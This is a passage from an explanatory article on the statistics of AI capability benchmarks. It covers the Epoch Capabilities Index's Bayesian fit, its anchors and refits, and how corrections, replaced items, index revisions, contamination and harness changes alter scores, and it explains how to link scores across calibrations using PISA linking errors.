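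A 90% interval is narrower than the 95% intervals used in most research on single benchmarks. If the distribution is roughly normal, it extends 1.64 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. A 90% interval of 3.2 points either way therefore means a standard error of about two points.

The *likelihood* is the part of the model that describes how far actual scores fall from the curve. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which can take only values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

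2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If σ is 0.1, scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, by 4.4 points around 95%, and by two points around 99%.

The fit estimates σ separately for each benchmark, from the distance between the observed scores and the curve. Epoch AI collects scores from its own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, so this noise includes differences between harnesses as well as chance in the choice of items. It also includes the effect of some models doing unusually well on one benchmark.

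An error that raises all of a model's scores together produces no scatter, so it doesn't widen the interval. The most likely causes are that a developer trains a model to do well on benchmarks or publishes only its best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges both problems. Results from Epoch's own tests and from independent leaderboards reduce selective reporting, because they are published whether or not the model does well, but they do little about training for benchmarks.

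### How much is a perfect score worth?

A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, but models do get such scores. Epoch AI therefore *clips* the data before fitting, entering any score below 0.1% as 0.1% and any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Two weeks after the announcement, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

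The likelihood formula makes such an effect unsurprising. Near 100%, it depends on the logarithm of the score's distance from 100%, so the step from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as the step from 99.9% to 99.99%. A 200-item test can't measure these differences, because its highest score below 100% is 99.5%, so someone has to choose what value to use for a perfect score.

Taken alone, a perfect score fits best with a capability some distance above the benchmark's difficulty. With a σ of 0.1, which is the centre of Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark, that distance in ECI points is:

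| Perfect score entered as | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 55 |
| 99.99% | 23 | 61 |

The effect on a published ECI should be smaller than these differences, because every model in the index also has at least four scores in the middle range. But perfect scores also help determine the benchmark's slope and difficulty, so they affect the ECIs of the other models tested on it.

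A likelihood based on the number of right answers would avoid the problem, since a binomial distribution can produce a perfect result. It would also give more weight to 100% on 2,000 items than to 100% on 20. But it would need the number of items and runs behind every score, and an extra term for the scatter that doesn't come from chance in the items.

### The anchors

The logistic formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. These versions all fit the data equally well, so the zero point and the size of a unit are set by convention.

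Epoch settles them with two anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. After fitting the model on a raw scale, Epoch AI converts every draw so that the two anchors land on those values:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

This conversion gives the anchors no uncertainty, even though they are measured imperfectly, and transfers their uncertainty to the other models. Suppose one draw puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0 on the raw scale, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a newer model at 5.0. The newer model's ECI is then 170. If another draw raises GPT-5 to 3.2 and changes nothing else, GPT-5's ECI stays at 150 and the newer model's falls to 166.4.

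Every published interval therefore describes a position relative to the two anchors. Intervals tend to be narrow near GPT-5 and wide far below both anchors, as these values from September 1, 2026, show. Epoch AI calculated them with the older bootstrap method, which used the same anchors:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
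| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 102.6 | 91.9 to 110.3 | 18.4 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |

The width of a model's interval depends on the number of scores and how well they agree, as well as on its distance from an anchor. GPT-4 is only four points from an anchor, yet its interval is wider than that of Claude Fable 5, which is more than 12 points from one. Some intervals are also lopsided. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so a single "plus or minus" figure would describe it badly.

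All the models share the anchors, so their errors are correlated. In the example above, a second new model at 4.9 on the raw scale would fall from 169 to 165.5 along with the first, and the gap between them would hardly change. Comparing their separate intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better, just as it does for two models tested on the same items.

The Bayesian method allows a better comparison of two models. An analyst can subtract the second model's capability from the first's within each draw. The share of draws with a positive difference is the probability that the first model is more capable, given the data and the assumptions. This probability would be useful at the top of the September table, where four models were within 1.5 points of each other and each had an interval about six points wide.

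Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting as the upper anchor. Epoch AI's early table, which lists the settings separately, has GPT-5 (medium) at exactly 150 and GPT-5 (high) at 149.6. By December 2025, Epoch AI had one row for GPT-5, labelled "high", with a value of 150. The difference is tiny, but "GPT-5" at 150 now meant a slightly different reference point. Epoch AI may also revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

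### Why a model's value changes

Epoch fits the whole index at once. If a new model does better than expected on a benchmark, the fit may lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which then lowers the estimated capability of older models tested on it. The Epoch AI FAQ describes such shifts as slight.

Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model released in September 2023, is a convenient example because a model of that age is unlikely to have many new results. Its values and those of two contemporaries on four occasions were:

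| Model | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | September 1, 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 102.5 | 100.3 | 102.6 | 92 |
| Llama 2-34B | 106.3 | 102.9 | 104.6 | 94 |
| Qwen-7B | 106.9 | 105.0 | 106.3 | 90 |

The December 2025 column comes from a special refit in which Epoch AI added models from before 2023, some with only three scores. The refit lowered all three values by two or three points but changed the ranking very little. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd, and hardly any other model moved by more than one place.

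The changes in the last column are much larger. Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B*, the index's current page on the model, gives a value more than ten points lower than three months earlier. Llama 2-34B also fell by more than ten points, and Qwen-7B fell by 16, which put it below Baichuan2-13B for the first time. The switch to the Bayesian method is the most likely cause. New data also arrived in those months, but 11 months of earlier refits had moved these models by only a few points.

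The September intervals were 91.9 to 110.3 for Baichuan2-13B, 96.0 to 110.3 for Llama 2-34B and 96.2 to 112.3 for Qwen-7B. Baichuan2-13B's interval barely includes its new value, and the other two exclude theirs. These were bootstrap intervals, which can't account for a change in the likelihood function.

The top of the scale is harder to interpret. The highest ECI was 162.5 on September 1 and 173 in December. Developers released stronger models in between, and extrapolating a line through the earlier record-holders gives about 169 for early December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175, so the rise is compatible with ordinary progress. But if the new method stretched the scale below the lower anchor, it may also have stretched it above the upper one. Separating the two effects would require values for the same recent models under both methods.

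### Is one dimension enough?

A single capability score relies on the assumption that a model that is better at one kind of task tends to be better at others. Benchmark scores mostly fit this pattern, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

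The assumption that a single scale can describe ability is much harder to defend when the data include people. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single scale can give the right order of difficulty for both groups.

In summer 2026, researchers responded with a version that has four axes: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark weights the four skills differently, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. When the researchers left scores out and predicted them from the rest, the four-axis model did far better than a one-dimensional one, by a margin of about 30 times its standard error.

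That result is strong evidence against a single scale for both people and AI models. It is weaker evidence against a single scale for AI models alone, because the comparison included the human groups, and the extra axes were meant to capture their unusual pattern of strengths. There are also signs of a second dimension among AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models stand out on it.

Fitting more axes also takes more data. The four-axis table was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated fits settled on different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as non-experts on every skill, and assumed that new versions of a model usually improve on the old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. On the axis for older question-answering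 tests, the positions of recent models came mostly from the assumptions, since hardly anyone runs those tests on new models.

Using one dimension can make the intervals too narrow, which is its main practical problem for most purposes. The ECI's likelihood treats a model's departures from the curve as independent from one benchmark to the next. But a model that is unusually good at programming will beat its expected score on every programming benchmark, so five of them, like five questions about one passage, provide less information than they would if the departures were independent. The error is largest for models that have few scores, mainly from one field.

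Epoch AI addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI calculates a field's index only for models that have scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The field indices are less precise than the general one because they can be based on as few as two scores.

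### Do equal distances mean equal gains?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A critic can reply that this equality follows from the choice of a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as about five ECI points, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%, but the scores provide no evidence that the two require the same improvement in ability.

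Other S-shaped curves might fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. More fundamentally, the index assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would still rank the models, but an analyst could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without worsening the fit.

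A different curve would probably not change the order of the models much, and a rise of 30 points would still be large. Small gaps between successive releases, and claims about whether progress is speeding up, depend much more on the choice of curve.

One of the main uses of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is to measure how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. It put the ratio between the two rates at 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. That interval comes from resampling the data, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which curve to fit. Other measures may not settle whether progress sped up, because they use different scales. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in ECI would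 mean exponential growth in the time horizon.

The autumn revision suggests how much the spacing can depend on the statistical model. Baichuan2-13B was 27 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2026 and 38 points below in December. The gap grew by about 40%, although neither model had changed. If the leading models of 2023 moved in the same way, progress before mid-2024 would look faster than in the earlier analysis, and the acceleration would look smaller unless the upper part of the scale had also stretched. Refitting the index with several plausible curves and recalculating the ratio each time would show how much of the acceleration depends on the choice of curve.

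## Why does a benchmark's calibration go out of date?

The ten-point fall in Baichuan2-13B's ECI most likely came from a change in Epoch AI's statistical method. Refitting a scale is one of several ways a benchmark can change what it measures while keeping its name. Maintainers may also correct or replace items, change the mix of tests in an index, or update the software that runs them. If items leak into training data, the meaning of the scores changes even though the test is the same.

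### Corrected items

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before it was added. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 had an error.

The eventual count was about eight times as high. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch AI released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

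| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two error rates unless the early sample was tiny. The second reviewers probably missed many of the same errors as the first.

The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which tracks Epoch AI's posts. A simple calculation shows why both could happen. Suppose a faulty problem always counted as a failure in version 1, and a model solves corrected problems as often as sound ones. With 42% of problems faulty, the scores would be:

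| Chance of solving a sound problem | Score before correction | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models grows from 35 points to 60. No model could have scored above 58% on the old version, and a reader might have mistaken that ceiling for a limit of AI. The example is extreme, because in practice some errors don't change the expected answer, and a model may occasionally make the same mistake as the problem's author. Still, such corrections raise the best models' scores most, so adding the same number of points to every old score would not bring the scores up to date.

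The old error bars did not reflect any of this, because a wrong answer key is a systematic error. Each correction also has a larger effect on the score when the test set is small. Epoch AI normally reports results only on the private problems, of which Tier 4 has 41, so a single correction can move a score by 2.4 points. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on that tier under version 2. If all 19 of the tier's faulty problems had counted as failures, the highest possible score under version 1 would have been 62%.

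When a benchmark's answer key is corrected or its grader is replaced, stored answers only need to be regraded, but when a question changes, the model has to be run again. Version 2 of FrontierMath changed problem statements as well as answers, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI keeps the version 1 results on a separate page and has added version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, so the other models have only version 1 scores.

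### Replaced items

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge, has existed in several sizes. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes 2,700. For a later edition of 2,500 questions, Scale AI removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them from a reserve pool.

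The test's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models, adopted it in October in place of the full exam. Two of the leading models scored as follows:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | HLE-Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
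| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The overall scores depend on the even split. If 80% of the questions tested reasoning, Opus 5.5 would score 74% and GPT-6 Astra 72%. If only 20% did, the scores would be 62% and 56%, and the lead of Opus 5.5 would be about four times as large as in the 80% case, even though neither model had changed.

A score on the full exam therefore can't substitute for a score on HLE-Diamond, even if every question in both is sound. The two sets may differ in their mix of skills as well as their difficulty. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that can search the web or run code.

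Leaving out easy items has a more predictable effect. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in its main index, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. On the 40 hard questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models always solved the other 30, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, so leaving those questions out would lower both scores and nearly double the gap.

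### A changed mix of tests

The main index of Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. The company revised it repeatedly in 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes | A score under this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Late 2025 | (ten tests) | GPT-5.2: 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Dropped three staple tests and added harder ones | Claude Opus 4.8: 61.4 |
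| 4.1 | June 2026 | Upgraded three tests, dropped one, changed the weights | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New graders and a corrected version of one test | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added two tests and dropped one | |
| 4.3 | Autumn 2026 | Upgraded one test and replaced another | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| 5 | October 27, 2026 | Added two tests, upgraded three, dropped three | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

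On May 28, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, the highest of any model. On June 16, it gave the same model 56, because version 4.1 of its benchmark contained harder tests. GPT-5.5 fell from about 60 to 55, so Opus 4.8 still scored higher. Opus 4.8 fell to 42 under a later version, according to the Portuguese edition of Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*.

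A reader who ignored the changes in version would wrongly conclude that the best models were worse in October 2026 than a year before. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 shared the lead in late 2025 with a score of 73. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 came out. The leading score was 61.4 in May, 63 in August and 58 in October.

An unchanged score can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 under version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and 58 again under version 5. The match is a coincidence, since 65% of version 5's weight is on new or revised tests. Artificial Analysis put the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at three points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5. But the 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet made it available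 to download. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind the leader.

The size of a point also changed between the two versions, so subtracting a constant would not put them on the same scale. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Between the lowest and highest settings, GPT-6.1 Sol's score varied by 10 points under version 4.3 and by 20 under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the range grew from 20 points to 29. One range doubled and the other grew by less than half, so no single multiplier fits both.

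Artificial Analysis has good reasons for revising the index. It dropped two tests, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, because they were saturated. A frozen index would have kept old and new scores comparable, but it would have become steadily worse at telling the best models apart. The company also recognises that revisions make scores harder to compare. When it announced version 4.2, it said it had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index for tracking capability over time.

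### Leaked items

When a model has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, it can recall some answers instead of working them out. Evaluators call this *contamination*. If p is the model's accuracy on unseen items and c is the share of items whose answers it has memorised perfectly, then

expected score = p + c(1 − p)

Suppose model B's true accuracy is 70%, and 40 of the 200 items leak into its training data. If B answers all the leaked items correctly, its expected score rises to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 76%. The leak doubles B's apparent lead over a 64% model, from six points to 12. B's standard error falls from 3.2 points to 3.0, so the inflated score also looks slightly more precise.

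The effect of contamination is difficult to measure because developers rarely publish their training data. One approach is to reword the questions, which should make memorised text less useful. In the 2025 study of paraphrased ARC science questions, two small models lost 6 to 10 points. This drop is only a rough guide to the effect of contamination, because some of it may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording, and a model that has memorised the underlying fact could answer the reworded question just as easily.

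Another approach is to remove the public questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It removed questions that had been public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the test's index fell by two points on average, but the median fall was 0.6 points, so some models must have lost much more than the typical one. Contamination in a few models would produce this pattern, but so could the other changes.

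Private items reduce the risk. Artificial Analysis doubled their share of its index's weight to 40% in version 4.2 and raised it to 60% in version 5. These figures include tests whose questions are public but whose answers are private. But privacy is not always complete. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Contamination depends on when a model was trained, so the same items can be uncontaminated for one model and contaminated for a later one. FrontierMath Erdős asks models to solve open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, nobody had solved these problems, so training data couldn't contain their solutions. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI had not tested any model with a published knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends)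 later than June 2026, which was before the first of the 17 was solved. A model trained in 2027 could have been trained on all 17 solutions, which would make the same set of problems easier for it.

### A changed harness

Even with the same items, a new harness can change what a failure means. Agents often ran out of time on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a failure often meant that the agent was slow. Leading models rarely run out of time on version 4.0, so a failure now usually means that the agent couldn't do the task. Artificial Analysis announced that version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0.

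SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had a similar problem. Its *sandbox*, the isolated environment that runs a model's code, could count slow but correct programs as failures. Artificial Analysis fixed this in September 2026. Models that write correct but slow code could score higher after the fix without having improved.

Another of the company's tests, GDPval-AA, shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a harness. Models carry out professional tasks, and AI graders compare their work in pairs. The results are converted to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and in which only the differences between ratings matter. Version 2, in June 2026, raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250 and, at the same time, introduced a new panel of graders and set human performance at a rating of 1,000.

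| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 | 1,638 | −252 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,769 | 1,531 | −238 |
| Gap | 121 | 107 | −14 |

Both ratings fell by about 245 points, but Opus 4.8's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 hardly changed, going from 67% to 65%. Most of the fall therefore came from moving the zero point. The remaining 14 points could reflect the longer turn limit, the new graders or chance. If the extra turns helped both models equally, they would not change the gap between the two ratings.

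The August update to the Intelligence Index also combined several changes, including new graders for three tests and a corrected version of τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank. Most models moved by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis reported a rise of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2. Under the June weights, τ³-Banking made up 14% of the index and the three regraded tests 30%. At those weights, either a 19-point gain on τ³-Banking or an average gain of nine points on the regraded tests would account for the whole rise. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to make one change at a time.

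A harness can also go out of date even if nobody changes it. FrontierMath gives a model's code 30 seconds to run on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". Faster machines in later years would do more computation in the same 30 seconds.

### Three dates behind one score

These changes affect different parts of the instrument, so a score needs separate dates for when the evaluator tested the model, when the maintainers fixed the items and answer key, and when someone last fitted the scale. These dates may be months or years apart.

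AA-Briefcase tests office work on long projects. Claude Opus 5 had a rating on it by July 24, 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) appeared, so the benchmark's tasks date from July or earlier. In September the company re-anchored the rating scale. It later released version 1.1, which changed only the statistical method for fitting the ratings, according to its methodology page. A version 1.1 rating for Opus 5 can therefore combine a test from July, tasks from before that and a scale from the autumn. The dates behind an ECI value can be even further apart, because each refit includes scores that may be years old.

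Each date also calls for a different remedy when it is out of date:

| Date | What can make it out of date | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A new harness, or an unannounced update to the model | Run the model again |
| Items fixed | Corrections, replacements or leaks | Regrade stored answers if only the key changed; otherwise run the model again |
| Scale fitted | New data, anchors or statistical methods | Recalculate from stored results |

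Models in the same ranking can have different calibration dates. When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the Intelligence Index, it freezes the model's AA-Briefcase rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The result counts for 15% of the index, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 contributes 9.8 points. If later comparisons lowered the ratings of models at this level by 100, a new model of equal ability would get 0.75 index points less than one added earlier. That difference is small, but the top two models were only one point apart when version 5 of the index appeared.

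Anyone who copies a score also needs to copy its dates. Raschka's online gallery of models includes Intelligence Index scores, and Raschka records when they were collected and checks the index version before updating them. Both details are useful even over a few weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points when version 5 appeared on October 27, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed it at 59 on November 17. The methodology page now describes version 5.0.1. The extra point could come from that patch, a new run or a small change that altered the rounding, and the label "version 5" would not distinguish between them.

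## How can scores from different calibrations be compared?

Suppose model B scored 70% in March and model A scored 73% in September, and the maintainers corrected the answer key and replaced the harness in between. Subtracting one score from the other gives A a lead of three points. But if B would have scored 74% under the September conditions, A is really one point behind:

73 − 70 = (73 − 74) + (74 − 70)

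Here 73 − 74 is the difference between the models, and 74 − 70 is the change in the test. The difference between scores from two calibrations is always the sum of these two parts, and readers can't work out the size of either part from the two published scores alone.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) had this problem with prices. Its index tracks the price of AI services, adjusted for the capability of the models. The first version showed prices falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But Zhu had taken the prices for the last month, August 2026, from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages. For the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. The index had fallen in August because the source changed. The revised version stops in July and shows a fall of 0.51 log points a year, or 40%.

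Zhu could find the error because the same models appeared in both sources. *Linking*, which converts scores from one calibration to the scale of another, always needs overlap in the items, the models or both.

### Three ways of linking

Educational surveys usually keep some *common items* in every version of a test. If 50 of the 200 items stayed the same between March and September, an evaluator can compare A and B on those 50, item by item. The comparison is fair but imprecise, with a standard error of about 5.1 points for the gap instead of 2.5. Item response theory also uses the other items. It fixes the scale with the common items, then estimates how hard the new items are on that scale.

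This method assumes that the common items are as hard as they were before. *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) lists several things that can change an item's difficulty, including small edits, a new position in the test and changes in what schools teach. For AI models, leaked items are probably the greater danger. If A has memorised the common items, it will do better on them than on the new ones. The fit will then overestimate how hard the new items are and raise A's score too much for solving them.

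A new harness can also make an unchanged item easier or harder. The OECD's PISA tests, which assess 15-year-olds around the world in reading, mathematics and science, moved mainly to computers in 2015. At the same time, the OECD stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong.

The second method is to run older models again on the new version, as *anchor models*. Suppose B's developer has withdrawn it, but five other models from March are still available. Under the September conditions, their scores rise by 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 points. The average rise is 4 points, so B's estimated September score is 74%. The standard deviation of the five rises is 2.2 points, and B's rise could differ from the average by about as much. Including the error in the average gives a linking error of about 2.4 points for B.

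Testers can't easily give the same students both versions of a test, because the students would remember the questions. The OECD instead used two equivalent samples of students in a 2015 trial to link its financial literacy results across the change from paper to computers. This gave a consistent link, but didn't show which items were comparable on paper and on screen. An AI evaluator can run the same model on both versions and check every item.

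Anchor models need to resemble the models whose scores the evaluator wants to convert. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, the best models probably gained the most, so a shift estimated from weak models would have been too small for the best ones. The newest model is often stronger than every available anchor, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. A change can also favour models with a particular trait, as when a longer time limit helps models that write slow code more than it helps others.

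The main practical obstacle is that developers withdraw old models. Unless regrading stored answers is enough, someone has to run the old model again, and a developer that still offers it may have updated it under the same name. Open-weight models are safer anchors because an evaluator can keep a copy, but they usually perform somewhat worse than the best models.

The third method is a *joint refit*, which puts all old and new results into one statistical model and estimates everything again. Epoch AI does this with the ECI. No test or model has to span the whole period, as long as a chain of overlaps connects the earliest results to the latest. A refit assumes that one kind of curve describes every benchmark and that scores collected years apart are equally trustworthy. If few models connect two parts of the data, errors in those models' scores can shift one part relative to the other. A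 refit also changes values that people have already quoted.

The capability scale behind the price index covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Zhu fitted ten of the benchmarks first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating the rest, which avoided a full joint refit. To qualify as one of these anchors, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models on each side of July 1, 2024, and enough variation among the newer models' scores to show that it wasn't saturated.

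Zhu's reason was that in a joint fit, recent benchmarks with few scores can distort the part of the scale that connects old and new models. Fixed anchors prevent this, but any error in them affects everything else on the scale, whereas a joint refit lets new data correct old mistakes. For a scale used to follow long trends, fixed anchors seem the better choice if somebody checks them regularly. METR had to make a similar choice in 2026, when it joined time horizons from two versions of its tests into one trend.

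### The linking error

Any of these methods gives an estimate of the conversion, not its exact value. If the two scores and the conversion have independent errors, the standard error of a linked difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + linking error²)

Suppose a new model leads an old one by six points after conversion, and each score has a standard error of 2. If the linking error is ignored, the standard error of the gap is √(4 + 4) = 2.8 points. The gap is then 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. If a linking error of 3 is included, the standard error is √(4 + 4 + 9) = 4.1 points. The gap is then 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +14.

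Testing the two models on more items would not help much, because the standard error of the gap would still be three points even if both scores were exact. To get it below three points, the evaluator needs more common items or more anchor models.

The formula covers only uncertainty about the conversion and doesn't replace the conversion. If the new test is four points easier and nobody has adjusted for that, a wider error bar around the raw difference will still be centred on the wrong value.

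Several comparisons can also share one linking error. If ten new models all seem better than an old one, a single bad conversion could explain all ten results. Linking error doesn't affect comparisons within one calibration, so the standard error of a gap between two of the new models doesn't need to include it.

### How PISA does it

The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) uses the formula above for every change in a country's average score, and publishes the linking errors (which it calls link errors). For comparisons with the 2018 tests, they are, in PISA points:

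| Earlier test | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | | |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

Students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year, so an error of four points is worth roughly two months of learning. If a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in both years, a change in reading between 2015 and 2018 has to exceed 10.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Without the linking error, 6.9 points would be enough. A country that measured every student perfectly would still need a change of 7.7 points.

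The largest error is for reading in 2003 and the next largest is for reading in 2006, so the errors don't simply grow with time. The reading test was the same in both years and had 28 items, compared with 138 in 2000. The shorter test may partly explain the larger errors, although the OECD doesn't give an explanation.

For 2003, PISA calculated the linking error from the items themselves. It estimated the relative difficulty of each of the 28 common items in 2000 and again in 2003, then applied the usual formula for the standard error of an average to the differences:

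linking error = √(variance of the changes in difficulty / number of common items)

The linking error came to 3.75 points. Monseur and Berezner objected that the 28 items came in eight groups, each based on a single text, and that the items in a group tended to change in difficulty together. Allowing for this raises the linking error by half, to about 5.6 points. Ignoring the grouping is the same mistake as treating five questions on one passage as independent when calculating the standard error of a score.

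Since 2015, PISA has estimated the linking error from the countries' results instead. Statisticians recalculate each country's earlier average with the new calibration and subtract the average originally published. The linking error is the standard deviation of these differences, estimated by a method that limits the influence of extreme values. The OECD leaves the published scores unchanged and includes the linking error when it tests whether a trend is significant.

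An evaluator could apply this method to the ECI. The autumn revision lowered the values of Baichuan2-13B, Llama 2-34B and Qwen-7B by 12.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Anyone converting the September value of another model of that generation would therefore need to include a linking error of more than three points, in addition to the model's own error bar. Three models are far too few for a reliable figure, but Epoch AI has published values for well over a hundred.

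### Trends that depend on the link

In large surveys, the linking error can be bigger than all the other errors combined, because averaging over thousands of students makes the sampling error small. Monseur and Berezner cite a 1988 analysis by Sheehan and Mislevy of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of US schools. The average reading score of nine-year-olds had fallen by about three standard errors when the linking error was left out, but by only one when it was included. Chance alone would produce a change of at least three standard errors about 0.3% of the time and a change of at least one about a third of the time, so the fall was strong evidence of a national decline only if the linking error was ignored.

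The latest PISA results probably contain a similar case. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average science score across 35 OECD countries was three points lower in 2025 than in 2022, which was not a significant change. If each country's average had a standard error of 2.5 points in both years, the standard error of the change in the 35-country average would be only 0.6 points before including linking error, and a three-point fall would be five times that. The fall would be non-significant only if the linking error were about 1.4 points or more, which is close to the 1.51 points for science between 2015 and 2018. Averaging over countries doesn't reduce linking error, because PISA treats it as uncertainty about the position of the whole scale.

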